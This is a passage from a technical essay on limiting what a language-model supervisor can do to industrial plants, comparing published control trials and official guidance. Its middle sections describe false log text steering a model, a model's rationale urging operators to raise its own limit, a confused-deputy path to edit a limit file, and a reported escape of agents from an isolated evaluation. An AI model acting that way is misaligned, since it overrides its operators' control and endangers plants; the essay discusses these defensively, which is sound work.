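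On the distillation column, a rule like this would have stopped the drift at a known distance from the specification. But the model presumably did better at unfamiliar operating points because it chose targets away from the specification for a while, and a narrow band would remove some of that advantage. A constant bias in the model's choices would also remain, up to the edge of the band.

The fallback needs a fixed reference too. If Rosenthal's gate had returned to the specification after a block, a drifting model could not have moved the fallback value. The results at the normal operating point offer some support for this, because there the last accepted target was the specification. When the feed flow fell by 20%, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it.

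But a fixed fallback is useful only if the plant can still return to it, as the seven refused returns show. The gate could test for this by simulating five minutes under the proposed target followed by a return to the specification, and accepting the proposal only if the whole run stays within the limits. It would then refuse the first step from which the plant could not return safely. This test applies the Simplex rule to targets, and it also depends on an accurate plant model and on disturbances no larger than the designers assumed.

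The specification must also pass the gate's own checks. Rosenthal's first suggestion is to move the target slightly inside the limit. The largest overshoot was about 0.0006, so a target of 98.9% instead of 99% should leave enough room, though Rosenthal hasn't tested this. The column would then run at slightly lower purity, and the owner would have to decide whether the product is still good enough to sell.

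## Influence that bypasses the parameters

The checks described so far, including the limit on cumulative change, apply only to the values that the model sends to the controller. Premise 1 requires that the model have no other effect on the plant. But operators read what the model writes, engineers may use the model to draft the limits, and it may have network access that nobody counted as part of the control system. False information can also reach the model, and one model may supervise thousands of plants that share a power supply.

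### False text in the inputs

Suppose someone falsely writes in the hot-water tank's log that a machine downstream now needs water at 65 °C. In response, the model holds the setpoint at 65 °C, the highest value the checking code accepts, although 60 °C would be enough. With a 10 kW heater, the extra five degrees waste 0.5 kW, or 12 kWh a day.

Premise 1 still holds, because the note can affect the tank only through the setpoint. Misleading text can't make the model worse than the worst-case generator in the substitution test. If the designers have proved premise 3, the tank stays safe, though it may run worse than it would without a language model.

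The stability template from Du and Chan gives less protection because it assumes that large errors are rare. If the false note stays in the log, the model reads it at every update, so one note can cause 288 errors a day.

Manipulated inputs can make robots controlled by language models act unsafely, according to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026). Such inputs could plausibly arrive through logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of computer security logs, points out that these logs contain text from outsiders who have no access to the internal network. Outsiders would find it harder to write in a plant's maintenance log, but supplier data sheets and contractors' reports also come from outside the plant.

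Designers could keep free text away from the model, but they would lose one of the main reasons for using one. They could also accept notes only from named staff, which blocks notes from strangers but doesn't prevent honest mistakes by staff. False sensor readings are more serious than false notes because they can mislead the safety filter too.

### Ten thousand buildings at once

Suppose one language model sets the heating and cooling targets of 10,000 buildings, and the checking code in each building lets the model shift that building's electrical load by up to 3 kW. A shift of 3 kW harms no building. But if every building's load shifts by 3 kW in the same direction at the same update, the load on the grid changes by 30 MW.

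Independent choices would mostly cancel out. If each building's load is equally likely to go up or down by 3 kW, the total has a standard deviation of only 0.3 MW. With N buildings, a standard deviation of σ for each and a correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

σ · √( N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) )

A correlation of just 0.01 raises it from 0.3 to 3 MW, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 30 MW.

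Buildings that share a model can change their settings at the same time for many reasons. They may receive the same weather forecast and electricity price, and an update by the model's provider reaches all of them at once. If the code in every building responds to an outage by holding the last setting for an hour and then returning to a default, all 10,000 buildings return to it at the same moment.

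Records from individual buildings may not reveal the problem. Suppose, as before, that one answer in a thousand is badly wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten buildings have a bad setting at any given update. If the errors have a common cause, usually no building has a bad setting, but about every three and a half days all 10,000 do. Each building has the same error rate in both cases. Du and Chan's model connects many subsystems through a network, but it bounds the supervisor's error in each subsystem separately, so the bound doesn't distinguish these cases either.

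The limits in each building still keep that building within its own safe set, but they don't protect the substation that supplies the buildings. A national grid could easily absorb an extra 30 MW, but a substation with 20 MW of spare capacity could not. To protect the substation, the designers have to treat it and the buildings as one plant with a joint safe set.

They could, for example, limit the total shift to 10 MW. A fixed share would then give each building 1 kW instead of 3. Alternatively, central code could let up to 3,333 buildings use their full 3 kW at any one time. Random delays would make the change less sudden. If the buildings start at random times over half an hour, the load changes by about 1 MW a minute, although the total change is still 30 MW.

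The 10,000 buildings are hypothetical, but companies have good reasons to use one model in many places. In *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) recommend that decisions in pharmaceutical manufacturing be supported by standardised systems that a company can deploy at several sites and govern centrally. They want each new site to check that it will use the system as intended, but that check might not cover a load that the sites share. They also warn that two language models can have overlapping weaknesses. Dividing the buildings between two models would therefore reduce the correlation by an unknown amount.

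### Operators who read the explanation

An operator usually has more authority than the model. The checking code prevents the model supervising the tank from choosing 75 °C, but the model might write in its rationale that the water contains bacteria and that the operator should raise the maximum to 75 °C. If the operator agrees and raises it, the model has changed its own limit through the operator. The original bounds then no longer guarantee anything, and the tank depends on protection that the operator can't change from the control room, such as a separate cut-out.

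An operator may follow bad advice because people tend to rely too much on automated systems and discount contradictory information, which researchers call *automation bias*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks have overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag, and have acted on incorrect advice from the systems. The report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

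The evidence that experts show automation bias is weaker. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker signs of the bias, or none.

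None of this evidence comes from control rooms with language models. Operators are experts doing their own job, which is reassuring, but they would also see a long series of good proposals. An operator who must approve every update reviews 96 in an eight-hour shift. If one in a thousand is bad, the operator sees a bad one about every ten shifts and would be right 99.9% of the time by approving everything without reading it.

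*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI in some cases, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator can check the claim that a relief valve is under repair much more easily than an argument for a particular set of MPC weights. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, so an operator might choose a maximum temperature before reading the model's recommendation.

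An explanation can also hide a fault. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which false meter readings shift an agent's estimate of electricity demand while the agent's explanations still describe normal operation. An operator who relied on those explanations would have no reason to inspect the meters.

Over time, operators may also lose the skills they need to intervene. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises this concern about people who become passive overseers of language-model agents. Many plants are already poorly prepared to run by hand. In a survey that The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security*, only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Losing a language-model supervisor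 is less serious than having to run the plant by hand, because the inner controllers keep running.

Designers can reduce this influence by showing operators less of the model's prose. The screen could show the proposed setpoint, the current one and the distance to the limit, all computed by fixed code. A request to change the limit itself would then have to come from a person with separate evidence, such as a laboratory result.

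### Limits drafted by a model

Some engineers use language models before a plant runs, to write the controller's code or the checks around it. A mistake at this stage changes the admissible set itself. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write the joint check on the gains of the three stirred tanks, with a gain margin of 2. The line should end in `(1 + 2*Kp)*(4 - Kp)`, but the model writes

```
Kp >= 0 and Ki > 0 and 9*Ki < (1 + Kp)*(8 - Kp)
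```

This is a correct test for stability and would work in a simulation of the nominal plant, but it includes no margin. It accepts a Kp of 3 with a Ki of 2, and that loop becomes unstable if the tanks respond about 12% more strongly than expected. Premise 2 still holds for the set that the code enforces, but the engineer's proof covered a smaller set.

A false number in a data sheet is more dangerous than a false entry in an operating log because it can change the limits themselves, not just lead the supervisor to choose a poor value within them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) identifies the risk that a language model will carry manipulated text from industrial documents into new documents it drafts. It reports finding no earlier literature on such targeted attacks, so nobody knows how common or effective they would be.

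If the same model writes the limits and supervises the plant, one mistake can affect both a request and the limit meant to catch it. Suppose a pressure vessel is rated for 100 psi, or about 7 bar. The model misreads the unit on the data sheet and writes a maximum of 100 into a schema that uses bar. Later, as the supervisor, it misreads the sheet the same way and requests 90 bar. The check accepts the request, which is about 13 times the vessel's rating.

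An independent check of the draft solves much of this problem. Du and Chan cite a system that generates verified logic for industrial controllers, and a proof that the code meets its requirement holds no matter who wrote the code. But someone still has to write the requirement. For the gain check, an engineer could derive the condition separately and compare it with the line in the draft. This is practical because the code is so short, and it would be much harder for a controller of several thousand lines.

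Drafting control applications may not remain separate from running the plant. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions describes how an AI assistant could build control applications from prompts. He says systems with suitable security controls might also detect new equipment and configure themselves. If a model can do this while the plant is running, its drafts need the same checks as any other live change, and something other than a separate drafting stage must limit the model's influence.

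### Access outside the interface

If the model can send commands by another path, the parameter bounds don't limit those commands. The other path may look harmless, such as a tool for writing notes. If that tool can write anywhere on the server's disk, and the tank's maximum of 65 °C is stored in a file there, the model can change 65 to 95, and the checking code will then enforce the new limit.

Broad access also lets other people use the model's authority. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from four other countries, calls this a "confused deputy". In the tank example, someone allowed only to write log entries could write one that makes the model change the limit file.

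Rosenthal's distillation system largely avoids this problem because the model can only return text and has no tools for opening a file or another network connection. Premise 1 is much easier to check for a model with this kind of interface than for one that has many tools and a list of things it should not do.

Many owners don't know what access their AI systems have. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for industrial automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the systems already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could. The survey covered other kinds of AI as well as language models, but an owner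 who doesn't know whether an AI system can write to the control system can't claim that premise 1 is true.

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet during an OpenAI security evaluation got online and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. In tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial lab, agents met every objective in eight scenarios and reached a control network from a breached outer network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The Booz Allen tests suggest that an unfamiliar network is a poor barrier once a model has access to it, but they don't predict what a supervisor would do with two setpoints, because the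 agents had network access and objectives to pursue.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, offers a way to restrict that access. Engineers divide the system into *zones*, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and connect them through *conduits* that carry only allowed traffic. The tank's model could have its own zone, with one conduit carrying the four permitted fields to the checking code, which would share a second zone with the controller. IEC 61511 already calls for a separate protective cut-out, which would be in a third zone that the model can't reach.

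Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that companies following these standards should have little risk from embedded AI. His view is reasonable for unwanted network connections but too optimistic for the other routes of influence. A permitted conduit can still carry a bad setpoint, and an operator can read an explanation in one zone and act on it in another.

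### What official guidance allows

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* (OT) means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

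Whether this rules out a language-model supervisor depends on the four premises. If they all hold, the model's choices affect cost and product quality, but the checking code and protective equipment determine whether the plant is safe. If one fails, the model's choice of an ordinary setpoint can affect safety too. The guidance doesn't discuss this distinction, so its text doesn't support reading it as permission for a well-bounded supervisor.

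Other parts of the guidance suggest caution. The agencies say that language models typically work in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, while predictive machine-learning models are more common closer to the equipment. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI persistent access into it. A supervisor needs a way to send settings back, but code inside the plant could request each reply and then close the connection.

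The recommendation to involve people conflicts to some extent with the same agencies' warning about over-reliance. A person who approves every update can stop a bad setting, but the model's output can also influence that person, who has more authority than the model. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses, which is more useful than asking staff to judge the model's reasoning. The agencies also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

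The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter about *agents*, AI systems that can plan and act without continuous human intervention. Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. A supervisor that returns two numbers is a borderline case because it has no tools but still acts on the plant without waiting for a person. On a cautious reading, controlling the hot-water tank might qualify as a low-risk task, but controlling a chemical reactor would not.

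Later documents deal more with networks and incidents than with setpoints. On 8 October 2026, the US National Security Agency published advice on *zero trust* for operational technology, which means continuously verifying users, devices and communications, assuming that an intruder may already be inside. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that older industrial equipment may not support the necessary controls. The SANS report comes closer to specifying the checking code. Its author, Michael Hoffman, recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits, capping the rate of change, flagging unusual values and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. These checks would help with premise 2, but they wouldn't prevent the well-timed setpoint changes that drive the mass into a wall.

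On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody directed. Lebanon24 reports that the guide mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its recommendation to keep records of rejected actions and prevent the agent from tampering with the monitoring tools is also useful for a supervisor. For the tank, the log would include every setpoint that the checking code refused, and the model would not have permission to edit the log.

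## How much authority a model needs to be useful

Every limit on a bad model also restricts a good one. If the hot-water tank's checking code accepts only 60 °C, the language model can't harm the tank, but the owner has no reason to use the model. A wider range increases both the good and the harm the model can do, though not by equal amounts.

### The price of each extra degree

Suppose that the ideal setpoint today is 4 degrees below the default of 60 °C. Near an optimum, the cost of a wrong setpoint usually grows with the square of the error, so the default costs 16 units. The code lets the model move the setpoint by up to w degrees in either direction. If θ is the ideal change and w is no larger than θ, the most the model can save or lose is

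best saving = θ² − (θ − w)² = 2θw − w²

worst loss = (θ + w)² − θ² = 2θw + w²

For this tank, the figures are:

| Largest change allowed | Best saving | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 7 | 9 |
| 2 °C | 12 | 20 |
| 4 °C | 16 | 48 |
| 5 °C | 16 | 65 |

The first degree saves 7 of the 16 units available. The fifth saves nothing, because the ideal is only 4 degrees away, and it raises the worst loss from 48 to 65.

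The best range depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it always moves the setpoint as far as the code allows, in the right direction with probability p and otherwise in the wrong one. Its expected saving is 2θw(2p − 1) − w², which is largest when

w = (2p − 1)θ

A model that is right 90% of the time should get a range of 3.2 degrees. One that is right 75% of the time should get 2 degrees, and one that guesses should get none.

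This calculation covers running costs but not danger, so every value in the range must already be safe whatever p is. p is as hard to know as the error rate in Du and Chan's template. The calculation assumes that a small step in the right direction helps a little, but on some plants only a large change helps.

### What the trials let the model set

The trials of 2025 and 2026 gave language models very different amounts of authority. The strictest ran a simulated room on fixed rules regardless of the model's answers, while the loosest let GPT-4o switch the heater and fan of a real greenhouse. Several others used the model to tune a controller. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) tested a model that proposed controller gains for four coupled water tanks, and compared the model with the methods an engineer would otherwise use.

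| Plant | What the model sets | How often | Limits | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room, simulated (Wang and colleagues) | One of five heating or cooling levels | Every step | Must match expert rules | The same rules | Agreed with the rules 91.5% of the time |
| 200 processes with delay, simulated (*A Physics-Informed Framework*) | PID gains | Up to 8 proposals per process | Simulated response must pass fixed tests | A tuning formula | Two hosted models solved 77% and 83% |
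| Four coupled tanks, simulated (Shu and colleagues) | Four PI gains | 18 proposals before use | Gains from −50 to 1,500 | Auto-tuning, data fitting, numerical search | Cost of 12.0 after refinement, against 11.1 for data fitting |
| Roll-to-roll line, simulated (*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework*) | Feedback gains | Two or three changes after test runs | Simulated limits, performance and robustness | MPC | Tension error of 1.04 N, against 1.62 N |
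| Mixing tanks, simulated (*From Detection to Action*) | Next operating state, pumps and valves | After a fault | Simulation and interlocks | None | 60 of 60 runs and 51 of 60 runs |
| Chemical reactor, simulated (*From Detection to Action*) | Setpoints of PID loops | After a fault | Simulation and interlocks | None | Found valid recovery actions fast enough for the process |
| Small greenhouse, real (*Large Language Models for Control*) | Heater power and fan | Every control step | Actuator range only | Other versions of the same controller | Followed the target, with no version best on both error and energy |

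Each of these trials shows what a model did with one amount of authority on one plant. None changed the size of the admissible set while keeping everything else the same, so comparisons between rows are rough.

In the heated room, training raised the model's agreement with the rules from 39.5% to 91.5%. The room receives the rules' action whether or not the model agrees, so this could only reduce the number of retries.

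### A greenhouse without an inner controller

The greenhouse in *Large Language Models for Control* is an acrylic box about half a metre wide, with a live plant inside. The model could set a 100 W heater in steps of 5% and turn a fan on or off. One version worked from the prompt alone, while others could query a database of earlier runs or use a predictor to simulate the effect of a proposed action.

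All the versions followed the changing target temperature, but the extra tools didn't reliably reduce the error. The paper shows the errors only in charts and gives no results for a conventional controller. It is therefore evidence that GPT-4o can run a small, slow heating system, but not that it is preferable to a thermostat.

One of the published examples shows why direct control needs more trust. The greenhouse was at 28.4 °C with a target of 31 °C, and the surrounding air was at 22.6 °C. After its database query failed, the model still chose 75% heat with the fan on, citing historical data as the reason. At those temperatures, the fan would remove about 130 W of heat at its rated airflow, while the heater supplied 75 W, so the greenhouse would have cooled. Both commands were valid, so a range check would have accepted them.

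In the other example, the target was 30 °C. The predictor gave 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80% heat. The model chose 80% and recorded it as the option closest to the target. It also mentioned a risk of overshoot, but the predicted overshoot was only 0.08 °C. A single line of code that picks the smallest error would have chosen full heat. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably compare the two numbers correctly, but the line of code always does so and uses less compute.

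In both examples the target was already a number, so an ordinary PID loop could have tracked it without the model. Letting the model change only the target would have prevented the fan mistake.

A study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. According to *A Physics-Informed Framework*, they compared a language model that controlled a water tank by itself with one that adjusted the gains of a PID controller. The first failed to regulate the tank. The second improved the response under normal conditions but changed the gains irregularly when the sensor readings kept drifting. The model was therefore more useful with less authority in this case, because the PID controller regulated the tank, which the model did badly by itself. A dwell time has to guard against irregular gain changes like those seen under drift.

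The same paper describes a servo-motor study by Arif and Rahim, in which a language model helped adjust PID parameters in real time within safe ranges set by the designers. This suggests that a model can supervise usefully within fixed bounds, though it doesn't show that the model did better than a conventional tuner would have.

### Loops that a formula can tune

Methods that need little computation can tune a single loop well without a language model. One is the *relay auto-tuner*, which switches the actuator back and forth until the loop oscillates steadily, then computes the gains from the size and period of the oscillation. On a simulated reactor with one loop, Shu and colleagues measured a total tracking error of 0.106 with this method. The lowest error a numerical search found was 0.102. Their language model reached 0.162 after 18 rounds of feedback.

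The 200 processes in *A Physics-Informed Framework* are also single loops, each with one or two lags and a delay. The conventional baseline is *internal model control* (IMC), a set of formulas that turn a process model and a desired speed of response into PID gains. In all four cases the paper describes in detail, IMC had a lower total error than either hosted model. In one case, the totals were 16.2 for IMC, 23.7 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 29.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

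The comparison favours IMC somewhat, because its formulas used the exact model of each simulated process. The language models worked from features of the response, such as overshoot and settling time, which an engineer can measure on a real plant without first identifying a model. But their prompts also contained ten examples of gains produced by IMC. The small model that did best, with 94% of first answers acceptable, had trained on 40,000 records whose correct answers also came from IMC. It learned to approximate the IMC formulas from response features, which is useful only when no process model is available.

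Before that training, the small model mostly copied examples from the prompt. It solved 31 of the 200 cases, and in 25 of them its gains exactly matched one of those examples. When it failed, it usually repeated the same gains in every later round, despite feedback on its mistakes.

### Two pumps that work against each other

The four coupled tanks are a harder problem. Each of two pumps feeds one lower tank directly and the opposite lower tank through an upper one, and the indirect effect is stronger. In the test, the level in one lower tank must rise while the other falls. The score is the tracking error plus a penalty for adjusting the pumps, so lower is better.

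Leaving the pumps alone gives a cost of 22.7. Tuning each loop separately with the relay method raises it to 28.6, because the loops interfere with each other. A language model given no information about the plant reaches 29.7. A local optimiser, which improves the gains in small steps, fails from all ten of the balanced starting points that Shu and colleagues tried, with an average cost of 28.0. A ridge of worse settings separates those points from the better ones. A narrow admissible set around balanced gains would also have kept the model from reaching the better settings, since every small step from there raises the cost.

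The language model did much better when the prompt described how strongly each pump affects each level. It proposed a high gain for one loop and a low gain for the other, and the cost fell to 16.9 in all ten runs. A local optimiser, starting from these proposals, then reduced the cost to 12.0. This division of work suits the model because it only has to find roughly the right gains, and the optimiser calculates the precise values.

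Tuning on a simulator also gives the model wide authority at little risk. The code accepted any gain from −50 to 1,500, but the model tried its gains only on the simulator. The plant would receive an ordinary PI controller with fixed gains, which an engineer can certify beforehand. The risk is no longer small if the model retunes the controller every five minutes on a running plant.

Part of the model's success came from the prompt, which included a sample answer with gains of 200 and 8 for the two loops to show the output format. When Shu and colleagues replaced these with equal numbers and removed a hint that one loop should dominate, the model no longer settled on one lopsided design. The average cost over five runs was 13.9, compared with 16.9 for the original prompt, but it varied more from run to run. The average improved because two of the five runs found a region that the sample had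 steered all ten earlier runs away from. A sample answer can therefore narrow the model's choices as effectively as a range check, but it can't guarantee that the model stays within a limit.

### Fitting the gains to recorded data

Shu and colleagues then tried *virtual reference feedback tuning* (VRFT), a method from 2002 that needs neither a language model nor a model of the plant. It works in four steps:

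1. Move the pumps up and down and record the levels.
2. Choose how fast the finished loop should respond.
3. For each recorded level, calculate the setpoint that would have produced it if the loop already responded that way.
4. Find the gains that best reproduce the recorded pump signals from the resulting errors.

For example, suppose the finished loop should close half of the remaining gap at each time step, and the recorded level rose from 10 to 12. The setpoint would have been 14, leaving an error of 2 after the rise. The fourth step looks for gains that turn such errors into the recorded pump signals. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer solves immediately.

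The best VRFT fit before refinement had a cost of 14.2, lower than the language model's 16.9. Choosing the speed of response for VRFT took 11 test runs, and the recording it also needed lasted about as long as three more. The language model needed 18 test runs. After refinement by the same optimiser, VRFT had an average cost of 11.1 and succeeded in all ten trials.

The remaining choice, the speed of response, did not require a language model in these trials. Setting it from the median of the rise times in the recording worked in all ten. Given the same rise times, the model proposed a workable speed in eight trials and reached its text limit in the other two.

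The comparison covers one simulated plant. Shu and colleagues didn't run VRFT on their larger example, which has three inputs and three outputs. On that example, the language model and optimiser came close to the best known cost in about 294 test runs, while differential evolution, a global search method, needed about 2,400. On the four tanks, differential evolution became reliable at about 360 runs.

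*Bayesian optimisation* is another common choice when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next settings where an improvement looks likely. On the four tanks it averaged 23.9 after 40 test runs, which was worse than leaving the pumps alone, and 18.5 after 250. The language model had a usable answer after 18 runs. That early guess has some value if each test uses up a batch of product and nobody can make a recording for VRFT.

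Shu and colleagues suggest a quick way to tell in advance whether a plant needs such help. The *relative gain* compares a pump's effect on a level when the other pump stays fixed with its effect when the other loop holds its own level steady. For two loops it is

λ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ / (g₁₁g₂₂))

where g₁₂, for instance, is the effect of pump 2 on level 1. A value of 1 means that the loops don't interact. The tanks give −0.06, which the researchers read as a sign of difficulty. But that figure is for pairing each pump with its own level, and their controllers used the opposite pairing, for which the value is 1.06. Their easy two-loop plant has a value of 1.88. The measure was right to warn against the first pairing, but it doesn't seem to explain why the second was still so hard to tune.

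### A schedule instead of a supervisor

None of the trials in the table compared the model with a gain schedule, although this is often the simplest substitute for a supervisor. The three stirred tanks show how little it can take. If φ is the flow as a fraction of normal, the rule

Kp = 1.2φ,  Ki = 0.6φ²

keeps the loop equally far from instability at every constant flow. This follows from the stability limit, in which both sides shrink by φ² when the gains follow the rule. At half flow it gives gains of 0.6 and 0.15, where the fixed pair (1.2, 0.6) would be unstable. Ordinary code can apply the rule every second from a flow meter, without waiting five minutes for a model.

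The schedule responds only to what the meter measures. A language model could also lower the gains after reading in a maintenance log that someone has moved the thermometer down the outlet pipe. This advantage arises a few times a year, not every five minutes.

The roll-to-roll trial also lacks an obvious comparison. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework*, rollers pull a long sheet through six spans, and a regulator multiplies each measured deviation by a fixed gain. The researchers designed the regulator on a simulation whose parameters were wrong by 8% to 50%, then let the language model retune it using data from a second simulation that stood in for the real line. The tension error fell from 2.36 N to 1.04 N after two changes. In a second test, in which the line sped up tenfold, the error fell from 1.67 N to 0.29 N after three changes. Model predictive control had errors of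 1.62 N and 1.01 N in the same two tests.

The study describes no similar retuning for the MPC, so the language model's advantage may come from having several attempts. The researchers had estimated the line's parameters from data to within 9%, but withheld those estimates from the design to make the test harder. An engineer could have put them into the standard equation for the gains and redesigned the regulator in one step. It is unknown whether the language model would beat this redesigned regulator.

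Classical tuners need authority too. A relay tuner deliberately makes the plant oscillate, VRFT perturbs the pumps, and Bayesian optimisation tries settings that may be bad. On a live plant, they need the same admissible set as a language model does. Their advantage is that an engineer can calculate in advance how large the oscillation or the steps will be.

### Tasks that begin with words

Language helps most clearly when a person wants to change the objective. In the greenhouse, adding an instruction to minimize fan use reduced fan use in every version of the controller. It also increased the error when the temperature had to fall, because the fan was the main means of cooling. An operator can write such an instruction without knowing what a cost function is. But the model needs to act only once per request, and its output can be a weight or a target that someone reviews.

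Describing a response in words helps less reliably. *A Physics-Informed Framework* tested its prompts with and without verbal diagnoses such as "insufficient damping". On the simpler processes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate was 75% with the diagnoses and 86% with the same numbers alone. On the more complicated ones, removing the diagnoses cut its success rate from 79% to 62%, while Qwen3.7-Plus's went from 77% to 79%.

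Language models should be well suited to recovering from unusual faults, because nobody can write a rule for every failure. The mixing-tank trial in *From Detection to Action* tests only part of this task. Separate software identified the fault for the model, and a database listed the plant's eight operating states, the permitted moves between them and the equipment each state uses. The model had to choose a state and switch on the right pumps and valves. GPT-4.1-mini did so in all 60 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 51.

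All nine failures came from two kinds of fault. With a false sensor reading, GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a bypass that the plant didn't need. With a worn pump, it switched on all the equipment it should have, but often switched on the worn pump too. The paper proposes restricting the model to the equipment that belongs to the chosen state. This would remove a source of harm without making the model less useful, because choosing other equipment never helps. Ordinary code could even look up the equipment, leaving the model to choose only the state. With eight states, a search program could probably make that choice as well, but the study doesn't include one.

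The two models took an average of 33 and 41 seconds to handle a fault. That delay is acceptable for a tank that takes minutes to fill, and for a distillation column. In Rosenthal's study of a distillation column, the model helped with unfamiliar operating points but did harm in routine regulation, which accounts for most of a supervisor's calls. Many plants would do better to call the model only when an operator changes the goal, a fault appears or a log entry reports a change to the equipment, and to leave the settings alone otherwise.

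### Nobody searched for the worst answer

The substitution test requires replacing the model with a generator of the most harmful permitted values, and none of the trials in the table did this. The room with fixed rules hardly needs the test. For the others, the success rates show how particular models answered particular prompts. Even 60 successes in 60 independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%, and these runs repeated a handful of scenarios, so they are weaker evidence.

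Shu and colleagues came nearest to testing the effect of bad gains by adding random errors to the model's gains. With typical errors of 10%, 25% and 50%, the optimiser still reached a good solution in nine, seven and seven of ten runs, respectively. But random errors rarely produce the worst combination, and the optimiser corrected them before anyone measured their effect. The result shows that the optimiser tolerates a poor starting point, but not what a plant would do if it received the bad gains directly.

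The roll-to-roll filter estimates the worst performance of a proposed set of gains if the line's parameters differed from the simulation by up to a fixed amount. This protects against an inaccurate plant model, but it wouldn't show which of the proposals that pass the filter would do the most damage on the actual line, or whether several accepted changes in a row could do more.

In *A Physics-Informed Framework*, examples of aggressive tuning led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to propose gains with an overshoot of 46% on one process and 17% on another. The acceptance test, which limits overshoot to 15%, rejected both. This is evidence that the test catches some bad proposals, but the researchers had asked for fast control, not for harmful control that looks acceptable.

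A proper search would be easy to run, because all but one of the plants in the table are simulations. The differential evolution used to search for the lowest cost on the four tanks could search for the highest instead, within whatever limits the designers propose for live use. For the roll-to-roll line, it could search for gains that pass the filter on the inaccurate simulation and perform worst on the "real" one. Repeating the search with narrower and wider limits would give the worst loss for each amount of authority, and running the language model within the same limits would show how much it improves control.
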